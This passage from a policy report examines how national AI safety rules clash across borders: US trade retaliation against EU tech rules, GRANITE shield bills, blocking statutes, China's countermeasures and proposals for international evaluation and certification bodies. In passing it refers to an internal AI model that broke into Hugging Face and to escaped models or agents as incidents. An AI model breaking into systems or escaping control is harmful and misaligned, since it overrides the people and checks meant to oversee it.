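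These were privacy and consumer cases, which DeepSeek could resolve by changing its app without changing its model. They still suggest that Chinese developers will sometimes comply with foreign regulators, and that a regulator can have leverage without a large market, since South Korea has only about a tenth of the EU's population.

Tencent chose to exclude the places where it might have legal duties. The licences for several of its Hunyuan models, which are free to download, state that they do not apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. This may shift the provider's duties under the AI Act to someone else, but it leaves the risk unchanged, because the files stay on public websites and a European who ignores the licence gets the same model as everyone else.

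The Commission's August letters reached companies in Asia, but it has not said whether any of those companies were Chinese. If some were, their replies would indicate how far developers with little business in Europe will cooperate on safety.

### What companies say about themselves

A Thomson Reuters Foundation study of disclosures by almost 3,000 companies worldwide has encouraged supporters of the Brussels Effect. Nearly half of the companies that mention the AI Act are headquartered outside the EU, and more of these are in the United States than in any other country, according to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times that describes this as a global ripple effect.

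Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that the same companies have "no legal obligation" to follow the Act. An American bank that uses AI to assess customers in Frankfurt will have to obey the Act there even though its headquarters are outside the EU. If it mentions the law in its annual report, it is acknowledging a duty or warning its shareholders of a cost. Only a company with no European business would be following the Act by choice, and the location of a head office does not show whether a company does business in Europe.

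The number of companies behind "nearly half" also depends on how many mention the Act. If 300 of the 3,000 did, it would be fewer than 150. Almost all companies in a sample that large use AI built by others and train no frontier models, so the study has little bearing on the handful of developers at issue. Mentioning the Act in a disclosure also takes little effort and doesn't show that a company changed any practice, and a company could change its practices without mentioning the Act.

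Surveys about delays have similar problems, and their sponsors have a larger stake in the results. ACT, a trade group for app developers that has received much of its money from Apple, surveyed small technology companies about regulation and reported that about six in ten in the EU and Britain had faced delays in getting frontier models. Respondents who dislike a regulation have a reason to blame it, and a small company usually cannot know why OpenAI or Google released something late. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so if British companies waited too, something else must explain at least part of the delay.

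## How home governments push back against foreign rules

A developer that objects to a European rule can ask Washington for help. Since 2025, American officials and politicians have responded to foreign technology rules with tariff threats, visa bans and bills that would stop American courts from enforcing foreign orders. Almost all of these responses concern rules on competition and online speech. AI safety rules have been a minor target so far, although the same measures would work against them.

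### The complaint and the reply

Objectors usually start with the cost. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) reports that 12 developers have probably trained a model above the Act's 10^25 threshold, seven of them American and one European. American chatbots get more than 95 per cent of European chatbot traffic, and Chinese chatbots get 0.03 per cent. American companies therefore pay most of the compliance costs, while their Chinese rivals can spend the money on research or on winning customers in Africa and Asia.

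Fines based on worldwide turnover add to the complaint, because they count revenue from businesses that have nothing to do with AI. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, while its AI business was on course for about $13 billion a year. Nagrath cites the Act's top fine of 7 per cent, which would be almost $20 billion for Microsoft, but that rate applies to banned practices. The ceiling for breaking the rules on general-purpose models is 3 per cent, or about $8.5 billion, which is still nearly two-thirds of a year's AI revenue.

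Other objectors care more about who makes the rules. Americans cannot vote for the European Parliament, but its laws affect them whenever a company applies one worldwide, as Anthropic did with its text watermark. Their own government may have considered the same question and decided not to regulate. Britain made much the same complaint about American antitrust law and passed the Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 in response.

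The free-speech objection comes mainly from disputes with Ofcom, the British online safety regulator. Byrne, in *America Strikes Back Against Foreign Censors With The Rulli GRANITE Act*, argues that a threat can silence people even if it can't be enforced. Ofcom sent 197 formal demands to businesses with American addresses between February 2025 and April 2026, and he counts four public refusals, all by his clients. A small company that gets a letter mentioning fines and prison may give in because obeying costs less than hiring a lawyer. Byrne concludes that recipients apparently obeyed the other 193 demands. That goes too far, since a company can ignore an email without announcing it, but many recipients probably did comply.

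European regulators reply that every country sets conditions on selling to its people. The United States does this too, though the foreigners affected cannot vote for Congress. American inspectors visit drug factories in India because the pills go to American patients. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, and the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. A developer that finds the AI Act intolerable can stop selling in Europe, and if it stays, it has the same duties as France's Mistral. American companies bear most of the burden because they make most of the sales. Fines are tied to turnover because a fixed fine large enough to deter Microsoft would destroy a small firm.

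That reply is strong for the AI Act's rules on models, which apply when a company puts a model on the European market. It is much weaker for Ofcom's demands on a message board with no offices or staff in Britain. It is also weak for an American who never chose to enter the European market but gets a European safeguard because the developer could not afford two versions of its model.

### Trade threats

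Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US government penalise a country for trade practices it finds unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory. TrendForce's *Google Fined €890 Million by the EU* (2026) notes that the penalty need not relate to the original dispute, so a disagreement about software can lead to tariffs on cars.

The threat of tariffs gives Washington a great deal of leverage. The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so one extra percentage point of tariff on all of them would come to more than €5 billion a year if trade stayed the same. By comparison, the largest fine under the AI Act's model rules for a developer with $20 billion in revenue is $600 million. The tariff would also hurt exporters that have nothing to do with AI, and they would complain to their own governments.

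In December 2025 the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) threatened to charge fees to European service companies or restrict their business. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists Mistral among the companies USTR named, along with DHL, SAP and several others. Europe has few AI developers that Washington could punish in retaliation for European rules, and Mistral is the best known. But the dispute was about other laws, which Fortune (2025) identifies as the Digital Markets Act, on competition, and the Digital Services Act, on online content.

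In June 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the Washington think tank that also published Nagrath's article, set out how the US government could build a case against the EU's Digital Markets Act if talks failed (*The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*, 2026). On 21 July Reuters reported that 25 members of Congress had written to President Trump asking for trade investigations. The letter, described in Foo's *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (2026), complained about the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, according to Stanciuc's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (2026).

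Two days later the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, complained that Google's European fines added up to more than 2 per cent of the EU's budget (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union*, 2026). He said that real dialogue needed a "ceasefire". On 24 July Trump announced an immediate investigation under Section 301. He promised that the penalties "will be entirely reversed" and predicted a substantial tariff (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). The Commission's spokeswoman welcomed talks but said the EU would preserve its regulatory "autonomy" (Euronews, *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine*, 2026).

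The announcement did not formally open a case. USTR normally has to publish a notice defining the investigation, collect comments and decide whether the foreign practice qualifies. TrendForce found on 27 July that USTR had not taken these steps. USTR's *Public Hearing Transcript* (2026) shows the usual sequence in another Section 301 case: a notice on 18 June, a portal for comments a week later and a hearing on 22 September. By early December, USTR appears not to have published such a notice about the EU's technology rules.

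The AI Act was not part of the complaint either. Greer's statement does not mention it, and the reports of the lawmakers' letter and Trump's post describe a dispute about platforms and fines. A formal notice could still add it, and could draw on complaints the industry has already made. In January, CCIA (2026), a trade association for large technology companies, listed AI rules in the EU, Brazil and India among its grievances in the "Special 301" review, a separate annual review of intellectual property.

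A later tariff proposal is separate from Trump's July threat and concerns manufacturing. In November USTR (2026) concluded that 14 economies had unreasonable policies that led to excess manufacturing capacity. Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026) reports that comments on the proposed tariffs are due by 5 January 2027. If the tariff on EU goods takes effect, Washington could offer to lower it in exchange for something else, including a change in technology rules. It has reportedly made a similar offer over steel. Penfrat (2026) quotes an October POLITICO report that the Americans would not reduce tariffs on European steel unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act.

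The US government has also targeted individuals and third countries. It barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and four other Europeans from the United States, accusing them of taking part in a censorship campaign. According to CSIS's *The New Containment Doctrine*, the administration has sought clauses against digital regulation in trade agreements with countries such as Malaysia, Indonesia and Cambodia. If such clauses covered AI, they would prevent other governments from copying European law, even while American developers still obeyed it in Europe.

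### Shield laws

The American bills known as GRANITE Acts grew out of 4chan's fight with Ofcom. The name stands for "Guaranteeing Rights Against Novel International Tyranny and Extortion". Byrne, who represents 4chan, published the first draft in October 2025 and then helped write Wyoming's version, HB 70. In Congress the following summer, Michael Rulli of Ohio introduced a federal GRANITE Act, HR 10174, and Warren Davidson, also of Ohio, introduced the HOMEFRONT Act, which has much the same purpose.

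| | Wyoming's HB 70 | Rulli's HR 10174 | Davidson's HOMEFRONT Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement at home | State courts may not enforce foreign judgments against protected speech | No federal or state court may enforce a judgment, fine, order or demand under a "foreign censorship law" | No American court may enforce a foreign censorship law that is inconsistent with the First Amendment |
| Official help | State employees may not cooperate, even under legal assistance treaties | No express ban | No government cooperation and no extradition |
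| Suits against foreign regulators | Yes, for damages | Yes, but only for a ruling that the order is unenforceable | Yes |
| Progress | Passed the state House 46–12 in February 2026, then stalled in the Senate | Introduced 27 August 2026 | Introduced 8 September 2026 |

The ban on enforcement would change the least because, as Byrne accepts, it confirms what American judges already do. Congress passed a similar law against foreign libel judgments in 2010. The ban would still help small companies, because their lawyers could tell them plainly that no American court would make them pay.

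Suits against regulators are more ambitious. Under HB 70, a court would presume a foreign censorship law unconstitutional unless the regulator proved otherwise under the most demanding standard in American constitutional law. *Wyoming's GRANITE Act Hints at Global Speech Battle to Come* (Allaire, 2026) gives the minimum damages as $1 million per violation or 10 per cent of the company's annual revenue connected with the United States. Byrne describes a minimum of $1 million or the largest fine the regulator had threatened, whichever was greater. By his account, four emails that each threatened $25 million would expose Ofcom to $100 million in damages, more than it spends on online safety in a year.

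Wyoming could hardly have collected that money, because the federal Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protects foreign governments from most lawsuits in American courts. The act has exceptions for commercial activity and some injuries, but regulating companies is a governmental activity, not a commercial one, and a state cannot add its own exceptions. Allaire reports that a committee chairman could not explain what HB 70 would accomplish. The bill's supporters plan to reintroduce it in 2027 without the right to sue.

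Rulli's bill would solve that problem by adding an exception to the 1976 Act for claims "under section 4106", the new right to sue. A company that won would get a declaration but no money. Byrne would have preferred heavy damages but thinks a modest bill has a better chance in Congress. He expects regulators to hate being sued in America anyway. The Office of Rep. Warren Davidson (2026) says his bill would also create a right to sue foreign governments and regulators in federal court. Each bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

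The European Commission is the most important foreign regulator for AI. Allaire doubts that amending the 1976 Act would be enough to expose the Commission to lawsuits, because its immunity comes from a separate law on international organisations. This may be less of an obstacle than he suggests, because the US Supreme Court held in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) that this law gives organisations only the immunity that foreign governments currently have. A new exception for governments would therefore probably apply to international organisations too. In 2014, a federal appeals court also classed the European Community as an agency of foreign states, though in a case about a different issue.

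### What a shield would do for AI developers

All three bills concern speech. Rulli's bill defines a foreign censorship law as one that restricts expression, targets it because of its content, or forces disclosures that would discourage it. The law must also conflict with the First Amendment. Byrne believes that "expression" includes developing AI models and that the bill would protect AI developers. It would protect them from some safety duties at most.

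A rule about what a model may write is the most likely to qualify. If a European regulator ordered a developer to make its model refuse certain political arguments, an American judge could easily consider that a content-based restriction. But American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death was not prepared to say that Character.AI's output was protected speech.

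US courts could decide either way on whether disclosure duties violate the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. A demand that a developer explain how it distinguishes manipulation from persuasion would resemble that requirement. A report on whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen is closer to ordinary product-safety information. California and New York also require such reports, so a ruling that the European duty violates the First Amendment would also cast doubt on their laws.

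Duties to protect a model from theft, or to test how well it can break into computers, regulate conduct, so they would probably fall outside the bills. An order to withdraw a freely downloadable model is harder to classify. American appeals courts have treated source code as expression, but it is unclear whether a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, also count.

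Even duties covered by the bills would still apply in Europe, because the Commission does not need an American court to restrict sales in France or to collect a fine from a company with European bank accounts. Byrne concedes that global companies with staff, data centres or money abroad would have to consider leaving those countries to get the full benefit of the shield. OpenAI and Anthropic want European customers, so this option does not help them. The shield might help a small American developer that owns nothing in Europe, but only slightly, since it already has little to fear from a European fine.

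None of these bills forbids an American company to obey foreign law. OpenAI could be shielded by one of them and still file every report the Commission wants, so the bills would not create a true conflict. A law that forbade compliance would be much harsher on companies.

### When the home state forbids compliance

The EU adopted its blocking statute, Council Regulation 2271/96, in 1996, after the United States threatened to punish foreign companies for doing business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute lists the American laws it covers, and European courts may not enforce judgments based on them. Companies must tell the Commission if the listed laws affect their interests, and they can sue in European courts to recover any resulting losses from whoever caused them. Article 5 forbids European companies to comply with the listed laws unless the Commission gives permission because not complying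 would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's.

The statute mattered little for its first two decades, partly because the two sides made a political deal in 1998 and American presidents kept suspending the most contentious part of the Cuba law. In 2018 Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored the American sanctions. The EU added them to the statute's list, but European companies left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total had explained that American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing. No European government could have replaced those banks, and Total gave up a huge gas project in Iran.

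The much smaller dispute that reached the Court of Justice involved Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank whose Hamburg branch bought its telephone and internet services from Telekom Deutschland. In November 2018 the United States put the bank back on its sanctions list. Eleven days later Telekom cancelled the bank's contracts without giving a reason. It also cancelled those of at least four other customers with Iranian links. Its parent company, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half of its turnover in the United States. The bank sued, arguing that Telekom had broken European law by obeying American sanctions.

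In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the Court of Justice held that Article 5 applied even though no American official had ordered Telekom to do anything. A company may normally end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests that it was complying with American sanctions, the company must prove that it had another reason. If Telekom failed to do so, a German court could declare the cancellation void and make it continue the contract.

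The judges also recognized how hard this could be on the company. They told the German court to weigh the aims of the statute against the losses Telekom risked in America, and to consider that Telekom had never asked the Commission for permission to comply. The compromise was humane but awkward, because a company has a better excuse for giving in when the American threat is more severe. The maximum German fine was €500,000, a tiny sum compared with the half of the group's turnover at risk in America.

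An American blocking statute for AI would have much more force. European companies feared Washington more than their own governments, but Washington is the home government of most frontier developers. If Congress made it a crime to give safety evaluations to a foreign regulator, a developer in San Francisco could pay a European fine or even give up European sales, but it could not move its staff, data centres and government contracts out of the United States in time to escape prosecution. The American export order of June 2026 showed how fast a developer in that position obeys. So far no bill in the GRANITE family would give the government this power.

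### China's countermeasures

In January 2021, China's Ministry of Commerce issued rules similar to the European statute to counteract "unjustified" extraterritorial application of foreign law. A Chinese company must report within 30 days if a foreign law stops it from trading normally with a third country. If officials decide the law is unjustified, they can forbid compliance, though a company may apply for an exemption. Anyone who loses money because another company obeyed the foreign law can sue that company in China.

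The European ban applies automatically to the laws on its list, whereas the Chinese one needs an official order, much as the British Act of 1980 did. Beijing can therefore choose which foreign laws to block. The ministry published no such order in the first four years.

These rules fit AI safety law badly because they were written with American sanctions in mind, such as those that might stop a Chinese company from selling to Iran. If the European Commission demanded a risk assessment from Alibaba because Alibaba sells models in Europe, no third country would be involved. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, also from 2021, forbids anyone to help carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and companies. It could matter if a Western government told businesses to stop using Chinese models and a supplier in China lost contracts as a result. Beijing's most useful tool against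 a request for safety documents remains the Data Security Law, which lets officials withhold permission to send them abroad.

### Did pressure change the rules?

Trade pressure can force a foreign government to drop a law. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies. Two days later, hours before the first payments were due, the Canadian government announced that it would scrap the tax. Canada sends about three-quarters of its exported goods to the United States, so it was hard for Canada to resist.

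Britain partly backed down after Congress and the US administration complained about its reported order for access to Apple users' encrypted backups worldwide. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had dropped the demand. Within weeks, according to press reports, British officials issued a new order that covered only British users. American pressure had removed the extraterritorial part of the demand and left Britain free to treat its own residents as it liked, which is roughly the result an advocate of sovereignty should want.

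The EU has been harder to move. In September 2025 its trade commissioner reportedly delayed a €2.95 billion fine on Google during tariff talks, but the Commission imposed it a few days later. It fined X that December and Google again in July 2026. These cases do not show whether the Commission dropped or reduced any fines under pressure.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. American officials had been attacking European technology rules all year, so the delay could easily be read as giving in to American pressure.

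The Commission gave a more mundane explanation. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following detailed technical standards, but the European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for writing them. Several member states had also not yet appointed the authorities that would supervise the rules. Anyone could check both facts, and both would have caused problems even if Washington had said nothing.

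In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, also asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission's spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems. This change suggests that political pressure had some effect. European companies had their own reason to apply it, since many of them make or use the products these rules cover.

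The amendments did little for frontier developers, the American companies that complain most, which suggests that American pressure was not the main cause. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in force, and the Commission gained its power to enforce them on schedule. The amendments also let the AI Office inspect premises and impose daily fines when a developer builds an AI system on its own model. OpenAI and Google benefit if they sell hiring software in Europe, but in their main business they face a stronger regulator than they did under the original law.

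The US government directly opposed the EU's frontier rules at least once, in April 2025, when its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Code was published that July, two months late, with its chapter on safety and security intact. The letter may have led the drafters to soften particular passages, but they had hundreds of other critics, including the developers, and the published drafts do not record who persuaded them.

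Influence over enforcement is easier to hide than influence over legislation. The AI Office has started slowly, asking questions but imposing no penalties. This could be because the office is small and new, because the Commission is afraid of tariffs, or both. Its decision on whether to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic is due while the US government is still collecting comments on a 15 per cent tariff on European goods.

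## Attempts to make national AI rules fit together

Governments could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on what to ask of developers. So far they have agreed on little that is binding, though they test models together, and several leaders called for a global body in the autumn of 2026. Proposals range from a common form for test results to an organisation that would certify whole countries. Most would save developers duplicated work, but few would help a developer whose home state forbids what a market state requires.

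### One report for several regulators

Governments would have to do the least under Christoph's proposal for a standard evaluation report. Each report would describe the model version, the testers' access, the hazards they looked for, how they drew out the model's abilities, and which statistical tests they used. Officials in Japan or Australia could then decide whether the result met their own country's threshold without repeating the evaluation.

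Such details can greatly change a result. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5 per cent of attempts, a laboratory that gives it one attempt will report a success rate of 5 per cent, while one that gives it ten independent attempts and counts any success will report about 40 per cent. A regulator who saw only the two figures might think they came from different models.

Under this scheme, each government would keep its own view of what is safe and agree only on what a report must contain. Christoph also wants companies to disclose who attacked the model in testing, for how long and with what access. For outside testers, he points to AEF-1, an industry standard on evaluators' independence, access and transparency. He wants a quick way to accredit these testers because so few are qualified. He expects the idea to appeal mainly to countries that import AI. Countries hoping to build their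 own industry may pay more for domestic testing to acquire the skills.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the natural place to agree on a format. Governments set it up in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. A year later they renamed it, dropping the word "safety", which the Trump administration had already removed from its own institute's name. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. Britain coordinates the network in 2026 and promised guidance on best practice this year.

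The members' most useful work so far is joint testing. In one exercise led by Singapore, they gave models the same harmful requests in ten languages, including Farsi and Kiswahili. They found that safeguards were often slightly weaker in languages other than English, and that people still had to check the automatic graders. No single institute could easily have run this exercise alone. But most of the institutes have no power over developers, and an institute that finds a dangerous weakness can usually only tell the company and its own government.

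Some AI developers already describe their policies in a single document that several governments can read. Since April 2025, the OECD has published developers' answers to a questionnaire based on a G7 code of conduct. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the first to reply. The answers are general, so they are much less useful to a regulator than a test report would be.

A shared report would reduce paperwork where European, Californian and Korean law overlap, but regulators could still disagree about what the results mean. American and European officials had similar evidence about the proposed merger of General Electric and Honeywell and still reached opposite decisions. A shared report also would not help if an American export order or China's Data Security Law stopped the developer from sending it abroad.

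### Accepting someone else's rule

A government can treat compliance with another government's rule as compliance with its own, as American regulators did for some swaps. California's SB 53 has a narrow clause of this kind for reporting critical safety incidents. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's and it aims to detect, assess or reduce catastrophic risk.

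A developer that tells the office it wants to use this route can follow the federal rule in place of California's reporting duty, but breaking the federal rule then also violates SB 53. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions. The arrangement covers only incident reports, so the developer still has to publish its safety framework. Even a thorough report to the EU does not satisfy California's reporting duty.

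None of the AI laws in the EU, South Korea, China, California or New York appears to let a frontier developer meet its safety duties by obeying another country's law. The EU comes closest. For example, a company that does not follow the Code of Practice may show the European Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". Meta could therefore submit the framework it wrote for California as evidence, but the Commission would judge it against the AI Act.

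The Act also allows testing bodies in other countries to certify high-risk systems if the EU has an agreement with the country concerned. If the EU made one with Canada, for example, a laboratory in Toronto could approve medical software for sale in Europe, and the manufacturer wouldn't need to use a European laboratory. The Toronto laboratory would still apply European rules, so the agreement would require much less trust than accepting Canadian law in their place.

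There are also few foreign rules for the EU to accept. Few other jurisdictions require developers to evaluate their models, and in the United States the safety duties come from states. California can't make a treaty with Brussels by itself, although its officials could reach an informal understanding with the AI Office. When American and European regulators settled their dispute over clearing houses, each had a counterpart with similar powers and a rulebook to compare, but the AI Office has no such counterpart in Washington.

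Even generous recognition would help only where two laws have similar aims. The Commission could accept a Californian incident report because both governments want to know about incidents, but it could not accept compliance with an American ban on foreign access as a substitute for access by its own inspectors.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its Framework Convention requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks to all three, offer people remedies, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. China did not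 take part in the negotiations.

The convention does not yet bind the countries that have signed it. It takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. In its first year, it received far more signatures than ratifications. The Biden administration signed it for the United States, but the Trump administration has shown little interest in such treaties.

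The convention would do little for frontier safety even if everyone ratified it. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each country must "address" the risks but may choose how, a compromise that let the United States sign. Countries need not apply it to national security activities, and it does not cover national defence. It also exempts most research on systems not yet available for use, so an internal model like the one in the Hugging Face break-in would probably fall outside it.

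The treaty contains no computing threshold, no test and no deadline for reporting an incident. The EU can implement the treaty mostly through the AI Act, while another country could rely on existing law. Both would then comply, and a developer that sells in both would have the same duties as before.

### The campaign for a global body

The incidents of summer 2026 gave governments a reason to try for more. On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland published an appeal during the UN General Assembly. The text, which appears in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has three parts:

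- companies should adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation;
- governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise;
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross agreed capability thresholds.

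The appeal launched with signatories from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, plus the European Commission. The original list did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or South Korea. Four days later, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported 26 countries, still without the United States or China.

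Press summaries made the appeal sound stronger than it is. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), for example, described leaders as calling for mandatory testing. But the appeal addresses that demand to companies, which cannot make testing mandatory for their competitors. The governments that signed could have promised to legislate but did not. They asked UN members only to explore the idea of the institution.

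Canada has its own plan, a "Technology Stability Board". Prime Minister Mark Carney raised it with other leaders in September, and his AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed an AI safety organisation with counterparts abroad (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). When reporters asked whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation and to $150 million for the researcher Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026). By 3 December he was saying that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

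The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 governments created after the 2008 financial crisis and which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone. Its member finance ministries, central banks and regulators agree on recommendations, carry them out through their own laws, and review one another's progress. If the AI version worked the same way, it could warn members about an escaped model and help them avoid writing contradictory rules, but it could not excuse a developer from rules that already conflicted. The Financial Stability Board also includes the United States and China, and Canada does not yet have the support of either for the AI version.

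After Carney raised AI governance with Xi Jinping on 17 November, the Canadian government said the two had agreed to strengthen cooperation but named no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). The article also cites an AFP report that Carney had proposed ways to monitor AI incidents and share lessons from them. Both proposals are modest enough that China could accept them without opening its companies to inspection.

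Governments and companies agreed on something slightly more concrete in Paris on 9 November, when they pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). Large developers had already promised in Seoul in 2024 to do much of this testing. Sharing warnings could be more valuable, because South Korea and most other countries have no incident-reporting requirement that would alert them to an escaped agent. However, a pledge cannot override a law that forbids disclosure.

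### Washington after the midterms

The American government rejected any push to regulate AI as Canada and others made their appeal in September, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). It objects that international rules would slow innovation. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, answered that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on, as Uuk reports. Her argument is unlikely to persuade officials who think they are in a race with China, though it may be true of banks and hospitals deciding whether to buy a model.

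Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. Uuk summarises a *Financial Times* report that the EU now hopes a weakened President Trump will make agreement easier, and is seeking one through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said working with Congress offered an opening but would take time.

Time alone may not be enough to make American and European AI rules fit together. The president negotiates treaties, and 67 of 100 senators must approve them, far more than the Democrats have. Congress can pass a domestic law on frontier models, but Trump can veto it. A federal law would still help Europe a great deal, even if it didn't mention Europe, because it would give the AI Office a national counterpart and perhaps a set of rules to recognise.

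The UN secretary-general urged countries to establish AI safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails, but only if the United States and China take part.

CERRE, a Brussels research centre, produced *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) in a project supported by Amazon and Microsoft. The paper recommends that the EU build a rival model of regulation with "middle powers" such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore, without waiting for the United States. Together with South Korea, these countries and the EU have more than 700 million people, a market that no developer would readily give up. But CERRE also finds that the middle powers prefer soft law. Combining their populations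 adds little leverage if they will not threaten to close their markets.

Unlike the looser schemes, the institution in the Nordic appeal could mostly remove the conflict between a European demand for access and an American export ban. If the United States joined a body with a right to verify safety claims, it would agree in advance to let foreign inspectors see American models. The conflict over Chinese audit papers mostly disappeared in a similar way once Beijing gave its consent. Without the United States, the institution would have to ask a government that had refused to join for access to almost every frontier model.

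### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and eleven co-authors, proposes the most demanding scheme. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards, check whether each country enforces them, and certify jurisdictions, while national regulators would license and inspect companies. The scheme follows civil aviation, in which a UN agency audits how well governments supervise their airlines but does not inspect every aircraft.

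Participating countries would enforce the scheme through trade. They would ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions or whose supply chains use such AI. They could also refuse to sell specialised chips to those jurisdictions. A country that wanted to export would therefore have a reason to regulate its own developers.

Under this scheme, a developer in a certified country could deal with one domestic regulator instead of many foreign safety laws. France, for example, could rely on American supervision of a company in San Francisco instead of questioning the company directly, and could complain to the international organisation if that supervision failed. Of all the schemes, this one would do the most to prevent overlapping claims from arising.

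There is some evidence that certification of this kind works. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP. Governments work hard to get off the list, but some pass the required laws and then barely enforce them, so assessors now examine results as well as laws.

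An AI certification scheme would lack the American support and financial leverage behind the money-laundering task force. The United States helped found the task force, and banks everywhere need dollars. If the United States refused certification for AI, the other members would have to ban American products. Europeans overwhelmingly use American chatbots, so a ban would hurt Europe first. Customs officers also cannot stop a free download, and it would be hard to prove that a car or a drug was developed with help from an uncertified model.

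To make agreement easier, Trager and his co-authors left military AI out of their proposal, which therefore leaves national security secrecy and the conflicts it causes in place. A common safety standard also would not reconcile Chinese rules on political content with American objections to censorship unless governments agreed to include rules on speech.

### The fear of weak or premature standards

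A common objection to these efforts is that an agreement among many governments goes only as far as the least willing of them will accept. The Nordic appeal seems to support this, since 20 countries could sign a text that committed none of them to pass a law.

The usual reply is that a common standard can set a minimum that countries are free to exceed. If 30 countries agreed to require tests for help with biological weapons, the EU could still require tests for manipulation too. This works for shared reports and minimum standards, but it is much less convincing for mutual recognition. Suppose State A requires tests for four dangers and State B for two, and each promises to accept the other's certificate. A developer could then test for only two dangers in B and sell in both states. To prevent this, A must compare the rules one by one and recognise only those that match, as American regulators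 did with swaps. That comparison is slow, and a government under trade pressure might rush it.

The other worry is that officials will standardise evaluation methods before anyone knows which ones work. Christoph accepts that these methods are changing faster than formal standards, but argues that a common format would standardise how testers describe their work and leave them free to choose their methods. Regulators could also use incident reports to identify tests that missed problems, and revise the format accordingly.

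That answer is mostly right, though even a form can go out of date. A form designed for models awaiting release would have had no obvious place to report the internal model that broke into Hugging Face. Christoph suggests using the Code of Practice's two-year review to update test requirements, but regulators would need a quicker way to change the form.

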